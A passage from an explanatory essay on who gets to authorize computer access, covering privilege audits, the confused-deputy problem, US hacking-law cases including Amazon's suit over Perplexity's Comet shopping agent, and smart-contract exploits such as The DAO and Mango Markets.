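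Whether a program needs a permission is a proxy for whether its developer meant to grant it. A developer may have granted an unused permission on purpose, for a feature planned for next month. That explanation is hard to believe for many permissions that let a program raise its own privileges, so a good share of the excess probably comes from carelessness or convenience. When the permissions belong to a person, there is no code to examine, so an auditor has to ask managers what the person's job requires.

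FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* (September 2026) reported that every user of US Customs and Border Protection's network, more than 76,000 people, had access to a highly privileged account. Department of Homeland Security auditors found the problem in a review that ran from October 2024 to December 2025. Any user could have changed other people's passwords, altered permissions or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. The agency blamed human error and its inability to track changes over time, and it revoked the excess privileges. If a clerk had used the account to reset a colleague's password, the reset would have complied with the access policy set on the computers.

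The auditors also found more than 100 paths by which users could gain administrator rights, and the agency had trouble identifying which of its accounts were privileged. A proof about permissions would have been valuable here. A tool like Zelkova, adapted to the agency's systems, could have shown that all 76,000 users could reach the account, and a manager could have quickly judged whether they should.

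Accounts commonly stay active after people leave their jobs across the Department of Homeland Security. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control*, reports that Customs and Border Protection failed to promptly disable 20 percent of the sampled accounts after people left. Earlier audits found rates of 84 percent at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (MeriTalk) and 75 percent at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (HSToday). The samples and definitions of lateness may differ, so the figures do not show that the department has improved.

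In 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, criticized the IRS for not consistently removing access to some systems from employees on administrative leave. They were still employees, so a rule that checked whether someone works at the IRS would have admitted them. The auditors thought that people who are not currently working should not have access, a stricter standard that somebody had to choose.

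### Permissions that change permissions

The paths to administrator rights raise another difficulty, which computer scientists identified fifty years ago. Some permissions let their holder change P. For example, the owner of a file can usually give others access to it, and some accounts can create new accounts. So even if P is correct today, someone may want to know whether a series of changes that the rules allow could ever give the contractor the right to read the answers.

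Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), called this the "safety" question. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and the subject's rights in each cell. Langweg, in *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model*, lists the six basic operations that change the table: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. A system's commands combine these operations and can depend on what is already in the table. For example, a command might let you give anyone else the right to read a file only if you own it.

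Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the safety question for every such system. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, a set of lecture slides by Rothstein (2005), outlines the proof, which uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The entries in the table stand for the symbols on the machine's tape, and each command carries out one of the machine's steps. One can arrange the commands so that a particular right appears in a new cell only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that always answered the safety question would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

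The theorem leaves room for useful answers in restricted systems, and Harrison and colleagues showed that some of these are decidable. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof for one restricted class relied on a false assumption, which apparently no one had reported before. Zelkova avoids the undecidable problem by analyzing a policy as it stands. Access Analyzer runs Zelkova again after each change, so the customer learns of a bad change only after somebody has made it.

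The safety question is hard because the table can change in endlessly many ways. The answer, if one could compute it, would tell the department whether the contractor could ever obtain the right to read the exam. His case is hard for a different reason. In September he already has that right, as anyone can see from the table, and the department needs to know whether he should have it. Even in the 1976 model, somebody has to name the right that must not spread before the safety question makes sense.

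### A compiler that overwrote the bills

Even when the managers would approve every triple in P and every check passes, the result can still be something nobody permitted. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

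Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that the company kept in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. Customers could also ask the compiler for debugging information and name the file where it should go. One customer found out that the company's billing records were in a SYSX file called BILL, and gave that name. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because it had the licence, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

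The policy table allowed the compiler to write to files in SYSX, so its action was in P. The customer presumably had no right to change the bills, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the company and some from the customer, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file.

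He considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with them. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to that directory might want it there. It could refuse to touch BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and the programmers would have to update their list of protected files whenever someone added another. The code that wrote the output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence, although nobody had changed it.

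Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, each of which identifies a resource and gives its holder access to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT. A customer who wants debugging output must hand over a capability for the output file. He cannot hand over one for BILL, because he doesn't have one.

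Engineers can close this gap by improving the specification, for instance by requiring that whoever chose the file has the right to write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of a program that is free from such attacks. They relate it to a familiar security property about whether untrusted data can influence trusted data. With a definition like that, engineers can try to prove that a compiler is free from Hardy's problem, but the department could not have learned from any rewording of P that its contractor had left.

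A programmer still has to decide whose authority each action should use. That is easy for a compiler that writes one kind of file for the company and another for the customer, but much harder for a program that takes instructions in ordinary language from several people at once, as some AI agents do.

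## Hacking law and AI shopping agents: who can authorize access

When the contractor whose marking job has ended opens the September exam, every computer involved follows its access policy. Whether he commits a crime depends mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, and it now covers practically any computer connected to the internet. One of its central clauses applies to anyone who intentionally accesses such a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Prosecutors can bring charges under this clause, and a victim who has lost at least $5,000 within a year can sue.

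The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not define "without authorization". It defines exceeding authorized access as entering a computer with authorization and then using that access to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Roughly, an outsider who breaks in acts without authorization, and an insider who gets into a locked folder exceeds his authorization. But the definition doesn't specify who decides what a person is entitled to. A university can keep its permissions in a table, but Congress did not make that table, or any other record, the test of authorization. Judges have had to devise their own tests, and they have tried several since 1991.

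### A worm and the purpose of a program

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself too often, and machines at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. The program got into computers through flaws in a mail program and in "finger", a service that gives out basic information about a computer's users, and by guessing passwords. Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so he argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the provision he was charged under did not cover.

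In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York upheld Morris's conviction. It reasoned that he had entered other people's computers without authorization because he had not used the mail program or the finger service in any way related to its "intended function", such as sending or reading mail or looking somebody up.

A program could detect part of this from a server's logs. The finger service expects a short request, such as a user's name, and the worm sent it 536 characters, more than it had room for. But applying the court's test in general requires knowing what each program's authors and owners meant it to do. Nobody disputed what a mail program was meant to do. The password guesses are harder to detect. The worm tested them against a file of scrambled passwords that any user could read at the time, so it could then sign in to other machines with a correct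 password, which would look like an ordinary sign-in in a log.

### Permission from the user, refusal from the owner

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's accounts on several social networks in one place. In 2008 it got its users to promote the site through their Facebook accounts, and their Facebook friends received the invitations. Facebook sent the company a letter demanding that it stop, and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

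In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit said Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough until Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. After that, Power "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). The court compared Facebook to a bank. A customer may lend a friend the key to her safe deposit box, but if he turns up with a shotgun, the bank can ban him whatever the customer wants. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough on its own to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

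This test is the easiest for an owner to turn into data. A letter has a date, so a program could list every request the company sent after it. But the program would also have to identify which requests came from the company, and a server records IP addresses, which Power had changed. The test also leaves the decision entirely to the owner, so a website can turn away a competitor's customers as easily as thieves.

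### Gates up or down

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, ran a licence plate through a police database in exchange for money. He was entitled to search the database, but his department's policy forbade searches for private purposes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Wu quotes the majority as saying that "one either can or cannot access a computer system", and the same applies to areas within it. Lawyers call this the gates-up-or-down test. The Court worried that punishing bad purposes would make it a crime for employees to read the news on an office computer.

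This test resembles the access policy P from the course example, in which a request is either on the list or not. A program could apply the test by looking up each request, without knowing why anyone made it. If the contractor sold the exam to a student while his contract was running, he would break his contract and perhaps other laws, but under *Van Buren* he would not have hacked the university.

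The Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or contracts and written policies as well. Another difficulty is that if a gate is up whenever the software lets somebody through, no successful intruder ever breaks the law. The mail program let in Morris's worm, and the login server let in the colleague with the stolen password. To convict Morris or the colleague, a court has to determine whom the owner had opened the gate for, and it can't do that from the software's behaviour.

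The contractor's case raises both difficulties because in September his account still works but his job is over. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar situation in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), where a man's login to his former employer's website statistics still worked after he left. Neither side disputed that he would have lacked authorization if he had used it then. Someone did sign in with his username more than a year after he left, but the court ruled for him because the company had too little evidence that it was him. The contractor would therefore probably be breaking the law in the western states, unless a court takes *Van Buren* to mean that only technical gates count.

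### Pages without a gate

hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional network, and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block its programs. At an early stage of the case, in 2022, the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA. The law firm Ropes & Gray summarizes the decision as holding that copying publicly available data by program is not access "without authorization". A page that anyone can read has no gate, so a letter cannot close it.

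Server logs come closest to settling this test, because they can show whether the server returned a page to a visitor who had not signed in. But owners sometimes leave pages open by mistake. In 2010 two men found that an AT&T server would give an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the device's identification number. They collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted one of the men under the CFAA, but in 2014 an appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether the law treats a page left open by mistake as open to the public.

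hiQ's victory did not last, because LinkedIn had other claims. Ropes & Gray note that a district judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

### A shopping trip with Comet

Unlike the people and companies in these cases, who ran their own programs, the AI company Perplexity supplies a program that others run. Its web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can carry out tasks on websites for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and the case has become the main test of how hacking law applies to such agents.

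The table shows the process for an invented customer who has signed in to Amazon and wants a phone charger. The process comes from a law firm summary, Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

| Step | Sender | Receiver | What the sender transmits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Comet, on her computer | "Find me a charger under $20" |
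| 2 | Her computer | Amazon | A request for a search page |
| 3 | Amazon | Her computer | The page |
| 4 | Her computer | Perplexity | A screenshot of the page |
| 5 | Perplexity | Her computer | An instruction, such as which product to click |
| 6 | Her computer | Amazon | The click, as a request for the product's page |

Amazon takes part only in steps 2, 3 and 6. Its logs would show her account, her internet address and two requests that she could have made by hand. They might also show that the clicks were unusually fast or regular.

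A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short text called a user-agent string. As the security blog Educated Guesswork notes, one of Amazon's complaints was that Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. A user-agent string has the same weakness as Bellovin's evil bit, because the sender fills it in. But the comparison is unfair to Perplexity in one respect, since the company considered the visits legitimate and thought the problem was Amazon's wish to block them.

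The customers' consent and Amazon's repeated refusals are both well documented. The customers installed the browser, signed in and gave the Assistant its tasks. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Amazon then built a technical barrier. Its complaint, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around the barrier. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and 29, 2025. On October 2 Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated October 31, accused Perplexity of using its agents to "covertly intrude" into the store. Amazon sued four days later.

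### The lockpick and the autofill

Amazon based its case on its ownership of the site. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes its statement that Perplexity may not go "where it has been expressly told it cannot". Amazon added that trespassing with code is no less unlawful than trespassing with a lockpick. It argued that under *Power Ventures*, a company needs the website's permission as well as the customer's. It described the Assistant as something like an efficient human shopper that works on its own under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its visits were Perplexity's visits. Amazon also argued that the agent exposed customers' data to security risks and made their shopping experience worse, for instance because it might not choose the best price or product.

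Perplexity answered that the customer was the one visiting Amazon's site. It said that none of its own computers had entered Amazon's, and that the Assistant acted on checkout pages only because customers had asked it to. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of hacking the store. In a blog post, it called Amazon's legal threats bullying. It also suggested that Amazon's motive was advertising, telling reporters that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

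The two sides agreed on most of what the computers had done. As with the employer's keystroke recorder, they disagreed about the standard. Here the question was whose permission counts when a customer and a shop disagree about how the customer may use her account.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco sided with Amazon, though she thought the question was close. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues and requires the side seeking it to show that it will probably win. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Perplexity enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Power Ventures*, which no court had applied to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order barred Perplexity's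 agents from customers' accounts and required the company to destroy its copies of data from those visits.

The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit had suspended it until the court could hear Perplexity's appeal.

### Who went through the gate

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a report carried by the financial website Stockopedia. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, since the CFAA covers only intentional access.

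The judges ruled unanimously for Perplexity on August 4, 2026, but did not settle the question about intent. Judge Milan Smith wrote that Perplexity itself does not communicate with Amazon's servers, because only the customer's browser does. In his reading, Perplexity also does not use the Assistant as a tool to access them, because the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not by itself entering Amazon's servers. The Assistant cannot be the one that enters either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access. Smith reads that word as meaning a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

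Smith supports this with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were a trespasser, customers who used the Assistant to shop might be guilty of helping it. California's computer crime law defines access more broadly, but the panel thought that it too depends on which person gains or causes the access, so the claim under it also failed.

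The panel still had to address *Power Ventures*. Smith noted that the court in 2016 had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook, and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The panel found a case about BrandTotal more comparable. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to people's computers, although the Assistant does more than collect data.

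The digital rights group EFF, whose description of the system the court praised, calls the result right both legally and technically. Its account of the packets is correct. But Morris never touched the computers his worm entered, and nobody doubted that he had accessed them, so sending a tool does not always excuse the person who built it. The Assistant runs on the customer's computer but follows Perplexity's instructions, so the panel had to decide whose tool it is. The panel's answer fits a customer who asks for a phone charger and watches the screen, but it would fit less well if she told an agent to keep the house stocked and then forgot about it for a year.

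The court did not decide whether anybody had authorization. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that once the judges had decided who had gained access, they did not need to rule on authorization, the $5,000 loss or the other elements. They neither endorsed nor rejected Chesney's view that Amazon's refusal outweighs a customer's consent. Under the opinion, Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' disclaimer that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

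Much of the panel's reasoning about access rests on the claim that no Perplexity server ever opens a connection to an Amazon server. An engineer could try to prove this from Perplexity's code or test it against the company's network records. Several law firms have advised AI companies to build their products this way. But proving the claim would not guarantee a win in court, because the judges left open whether a company that controls its agent more closely might gain access itself, and network logs do not record that control.

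### Rehearing, a new complaint and the iPhone

On August 18, Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). Amazon also argued that the panel had used the wrong standard for reviewing Chesney's order, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). On September 10 the court denied the request, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

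The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the Ninth Circuit. Amazon also blocked Meta's AI system, Muse, from its store. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on November 20 that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

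Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by December 1 the judge had struck out part of the new complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. Amazon still has to prove those claims. But the August ruling depended on the court record of how Comet worked, and it would not protect a version in which Perplexity's servers contact Amazon themselves, even though a customer on her phone might notice no difference.

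### Whose errand the agent runs

For this reason, Wu, a lawyer, thinks server location is a poor test. Many agents already run on their makers' machines, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer. He proposes asking whom the agent is acting for. An AI company would be presumed to share its customer's authorization as long as its agent does what she asked. The website could overturn the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the company's own interests. Perplexity would win under this test, because Chesney found that it had transmitted customers' data to carry out their requests.

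Wu's test reflects what people care about better than a network diagram does, but it is much harder to apply from records. Suppose the agent looks at forty chargers before it buys one. It may be comparing prices for the customer, or Perplexity may be building a price database, and Amazon would receive the same forty requests either way. Wu concedes that the website never sees the customer's instruction, and expects the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit to fill that gap.

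That evidence may be difficult to collect. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, points out that the records (the instruction, the session history, the buttons the agent pressed) can be split between the customer's device, her account and the AI company's servers. In Amazon's suit, Perplexity is a party and has to hand over relevant records. If a website sued a customer instead, the AI company would not be a party and might already have deleted the records on its ordinary schedule.

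Such suits are now more likely, at least in theory. Goldman, the law professor who criticized the Malwarebytes rulings, asks in a comment on McCarthy's post what the decision means for Perplexity's customers, since the court said they are the ones who gain access. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use agents in breach of its rules, though Wu found no sign in the record that it had done so to anyone who used the Assistant. A customer with a valid account and password would have a good defence to a hacking claim if only technical barriers count as gates, but a weaker one if the terms of service count too. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Van Buren*.

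## Smart contracts: when code was meant to be the whole rule

Some developers of financial software have tried to avoid arguments about terms of service and technical gates by making the program the only rule. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of. The program holds money and moves it according to its code. Anyone can send it a request. The computers each run the code and record the result they agree on, so no bank approves the payment, and usually nobody can reverse it.

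This approach's slogan is "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the phrase around 1999, when he argued that software restricts what people can do much as laws do. Blockchain enthusiasts turned his observation into a rule about what people may do. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes this rule as the theory that any activity on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the underlying code.

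There is a serious argument for treating the code as the whole rule. The parties to a smart contract are often anonymous and live under different legal systems, and the code is the one text they have all accepted. It applies the same way to everyone, and anyone can read it before paying in. If a judge can later declare a payment wrongful, users are bound by rules they could not have looked up.

In the university course, P was the list of permitted actions and M was the list of actions the people in charge would approve. Believers in "code is law" hold that M is the same as P, because the participants never agreed to anything else. On that view, "authorized" is no longer a matter of judgment, and nobody can steal from a contract by using its own functions.

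### The DAO

The best-known test of the idea came in 2016 with The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. People bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and were supposed to vote on which projects to finance. In July 2017, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reported that The DAO had sold about 1.15 billion tokens between April 30 and May 28, 2016, for about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million.

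The fund's website explained how the fund worked but said the explanations were only educational. If they conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation."

A token holder who disliked the majority's choices could "split", which meant moving her share of the ether into a new fund with the same code. Somewhat simplified, the contract handled a split in this order:

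1. Look up how much ether the holder is owed.
2. Send it.
3. Set the holder's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, and the payment can set that program running. Suppose a holder is owed 100 ether and has it sent to a program that responds to each payment by requesting another split. The second request arrives before the contract has reached step 3, so the recorded balance is still 100 and the contract sends another 100. After thirty rounds the holder has 3,000 ether.

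On June 17, 2016, somebody used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a new fund of his own. *The New York Times* put the loss at more than $50 million. The code prevented him from spending the ether for 27 days. The next day, an anonymous writer claiming to be the attacker posted a letter. He said he had studied the code, found a "feature" that rewarded splitting with additional ether, and rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether. He threatened to sue anyone who took it away. Nobody confirmed who wrote the letter, but his argument is hard to fault on the fund's own terms.

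A few days later, volunteers who called themselves the Robin Hood Group used the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether, about 7 million, to return it to the token holders. The ledger shows the same kind of repeated split in both cases. People called the first a theft and the second a rescue because of what they believed each party meant to do with the money.

Ethereum's developers first proposed software that would refuse any transaction moving the attacker's ether. They dropped the plan when researchers found that attackers could use the change to overload the network. The alternative was a "hard fork", a new version of the software that would alter the ledger and move the ether to a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. In an informal online vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, about 87 percent favoured the fork, although voters held only around 5 percent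 of all ether. No code enforced the result, and the fork happened on July 20 because most of the people who ran the network's computers chose to install the new version.

A minority refused the fork and kept running the old software. Their network, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the code's rule held there, so the attacker kept his coins on its ledger. Its currency has always traded well below ether. The minority's objection was reasonable, since a ledger that a majority can rewrite in one emergency offers less certainty in the next. But the holders had lost their money through an obvious mistake, and the 27-day delay made the loss unusually easy to undo. Other networks have since chosen to fork as well. Gnosis Chain, for example, carried out a hard fork to recover $9 million lost in an attack on the trading service Balancer, DL News reported.

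No court ruled on the withdrawal. The people who overrode the code were mostly Ethereum users and developers, who applied an ordinary idea of theft. The SEC considered only the sale of the tokens. It concluded that the tokens were securities whatever the website said, and that automating a transaction does not exempt it from securities law, but it brought no charges.

### Mango Markets

The first American criminal case about manipulating a cryptocurrency market centered on a program that had worked as written. Mango Markets let users trade on the Solana blockchain and borrow against whatever was in their accounts. The program valued each account using prices from outside exchanges.

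In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and used one to sell the other more than 400 million perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own token. The value of these contracts follows the token's price, so each one-cent rise added more than $4 million to the buying account and took the same amount from the selling one. He then bought MNGO heavily on the outside exchanges, and its price rose more than tenfold within an hour. The buying account now showed a very large gain, so the program let him borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against it. When the price fell back, his collateral was nearly worthless, and he abandoned both accounts.

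Eisenberg soon identified himself and described the trades as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". Holders of MNGO then approved a settlement under which he returned about $67 million, kept the rest, and received their promise not to pursue a criminal investigation. The vote did not bind the Justice Department, which had him arrested in December 2022.

At his trial in New York in April 2024, the defence argued that he had broken no law because Mango Markets had allowed the trades. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes the prosecutors' reply: "The more he pumped, the more he could steal". The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications).

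On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated Eisenberg's two commodities convictions because the government had not shown that the case belonged in a New York court (Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico). Prosecutors could consider retrying him on those charges. Subramanian also overturned the third conviction, for wire fraud, and acquitted him. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge concluded the evidence did not support the jury's finding that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango Markets.

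Prosecutors had argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg falsely implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian answered that Mango Markets had no terms of service and that no evidence at trial showed that its borrowing function carried a duty to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could as well have said "access collateral". The program itself had measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

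Supporters of "code is law" welcomed the ruling, but Subramanian did not adopt their position. He asked what Eisenberg had represented to anyone, and found nothing false because, in his view, the trial evidence did not show that borrowers on Mango Markets promised to repay. If the site had stated that each borrower promised to repay, the same click on the same program could have been a lie. The ruling also limits where the program's rules apply. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can help define what its participants may expect of each other, but that the court did not consider them relevant to Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges. The court judged those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

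The government appealed and filed its main brief on December 22, 2025. According to DL News, it argues that the plain meaning of "borrow" conveys an intent to repay, and that the judge overlooked Mango's user guide, which said borrowers must pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan. The prosecutors also deny that lending through a program makes the case special. Banks use programs to approve loans too, they say, and people controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg.

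The user guide is the government's best evidence because it explains, outside the code, what the code was for. But it may not settle the point. On Mango, as on similar services, the program could sell a borrower's collateral if the borrower's ratio fell too low. One can read the guide as imposing a duty to keep the ratio up, or as a warning about what the program will do if it falls. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because somebody who lies on a loan form deceives the bank's program, whereas Mango's program took its prices from real trades. Eisenberg made those trades to move the prices, which is why manipulation seems a more natural charge than lying. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported by October 2026.

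### The brothers and the bots

The prosecution of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concerned the order in which Ethereum records transactions. Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every twelve seconds, and a computer called a validator proposes each block. Traders can profit from the order of transactions within a block. For example, a trading program, or bot, that detects a large pending purchase can buy the same coin first, then sell it right after the purchase raises the price. Traders call such profits maximal extractable value, or MEV.

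Many validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists assemble profitable blocks for them. It hides a block's contents until the validator has signed for it, so the validator cannot break up the bots' trades. Prosecutors say that in April 2023 the brothers waited until one of their own validators was due to propose a block, then offered to buy some rarely traded coins as bait. They sent MEV-Boost an invalid signature, which caused it to reveal the block, and then changed the block's contents.

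| Position | What the bots had arranged | What the ledger recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bot buys the coin | A bot buys the coin |
| 2 | The brothers buy the coin | The brothers sell the coin |
| 3 | The bot sells at a profit | The bot is left holding a coin that it cannot sell for a useful price |

The bots had spent about $25 million, which the brothers collected through their sales. The traders who lost the money made their living by trading ahead of other people, also without asking permission. At the trial, Unchained reported, the prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch" and the defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball".

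The trial began in October 2025. One dispute before Judge Jessica Clarke was whether the brothers needed to know that their conduct was illegal. Prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know", DL News reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025), the jurors deliberated for three days before telling Clarke that they could not agree, and she declared a mistrial on November 7. The jurors wrote that some of them had cried and many had not slept. Three days after the mistrial, the government asked for a new trial as early as February.

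The brothers instead asked Clarke to acquit them or, failing that, to dismiss the charges, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, filed a brief supporting them. At a hearing in early 2026, covered in DL News' *Court dispatch*, the defense relied on Eisenberg's acquittal. Patrick Looby, James's lawyer, said that Ethereum and MEV-Boost had no terms of service either, and that a proposed transaction contains no promise about the order in which the ledger will record it.

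Clarke then asked about slashing, an automatic penalty the brothers had incurred through the invalid signature. "Does that operate like a rule?" Looby said it was merely a "disincentive". The question resembles the one about Mango's health ratio. A driver may lose $40 to a parking fee or to a fine for parking illegally, and the deduction from her account is the same. Ethereum's code specifies the penalty exactly but does not determine whether a validator who accepts it has broken a rule or paid a price.

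The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, replied that terms of service did not matter because the brothers had meant nearly every step to trick the bots. She also argued that other evidence made the case very different from Eisenberg's. According to its written specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks, and Flashbots, which created it, fixed the flaw within 24 hours. This is strong evidence of what the designers intended, but weaker evidence that the brothers had promised the bots anything. Clarke said that she would rule on the acquittal request before scheduling a new trial, which would not begin before November 2026.

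### What a proof would have prevented

Formal verification would probably have saved The DAO. An engineer trying to prove that the contract never pays a holder more than her share would have got stuck at step 2, because the holder can withdraw again while the old balance is still on record. Swapping steps 2 and 3 removes the problem. This is the type of flaw ARIA has in mind when it promises to leave attackers nothing to find.

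But somebody has to state that property, and under The DAO's terms the code was the only statement of what holders were owed. If a contract's code is its only specification, the contract always meets it, even if it pays out thirty times. Anyone who verifies a smart contract therefore gives up the pure form of "code is law", because the verifier needs a separate specification of what the program should do. A withdrawal can violate that specification even though the program allowed it.

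A second text would not have been enough at Mango Markets. Suppose the developers had proved that no account can borrow more than a set fraction of its collateral, valued at the latest reported price. Eisenberg's loans stayed within that limit, as far as the court record shows. To stop him, the developers would have needed a world model that included a trader who can move the reported price and an estimate of what it costs to move it by a given amount. That cost depends on how many people are trading MNGO that afternoon, which studying the contract would not reveal.

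The developers could instead have proved something that doesn't depend on prices, such as a $1 million cap on all loans against MNGO. The proof would hold even if the price rose a thousandfold. But the cap would block honest borrowers once it was reached, and somebody would have to decide how much honest business to give up. Neither proof would identify manipulation, because a rich believer in MNGO who bought the same amount on the same exchanges would raise its price just as far.

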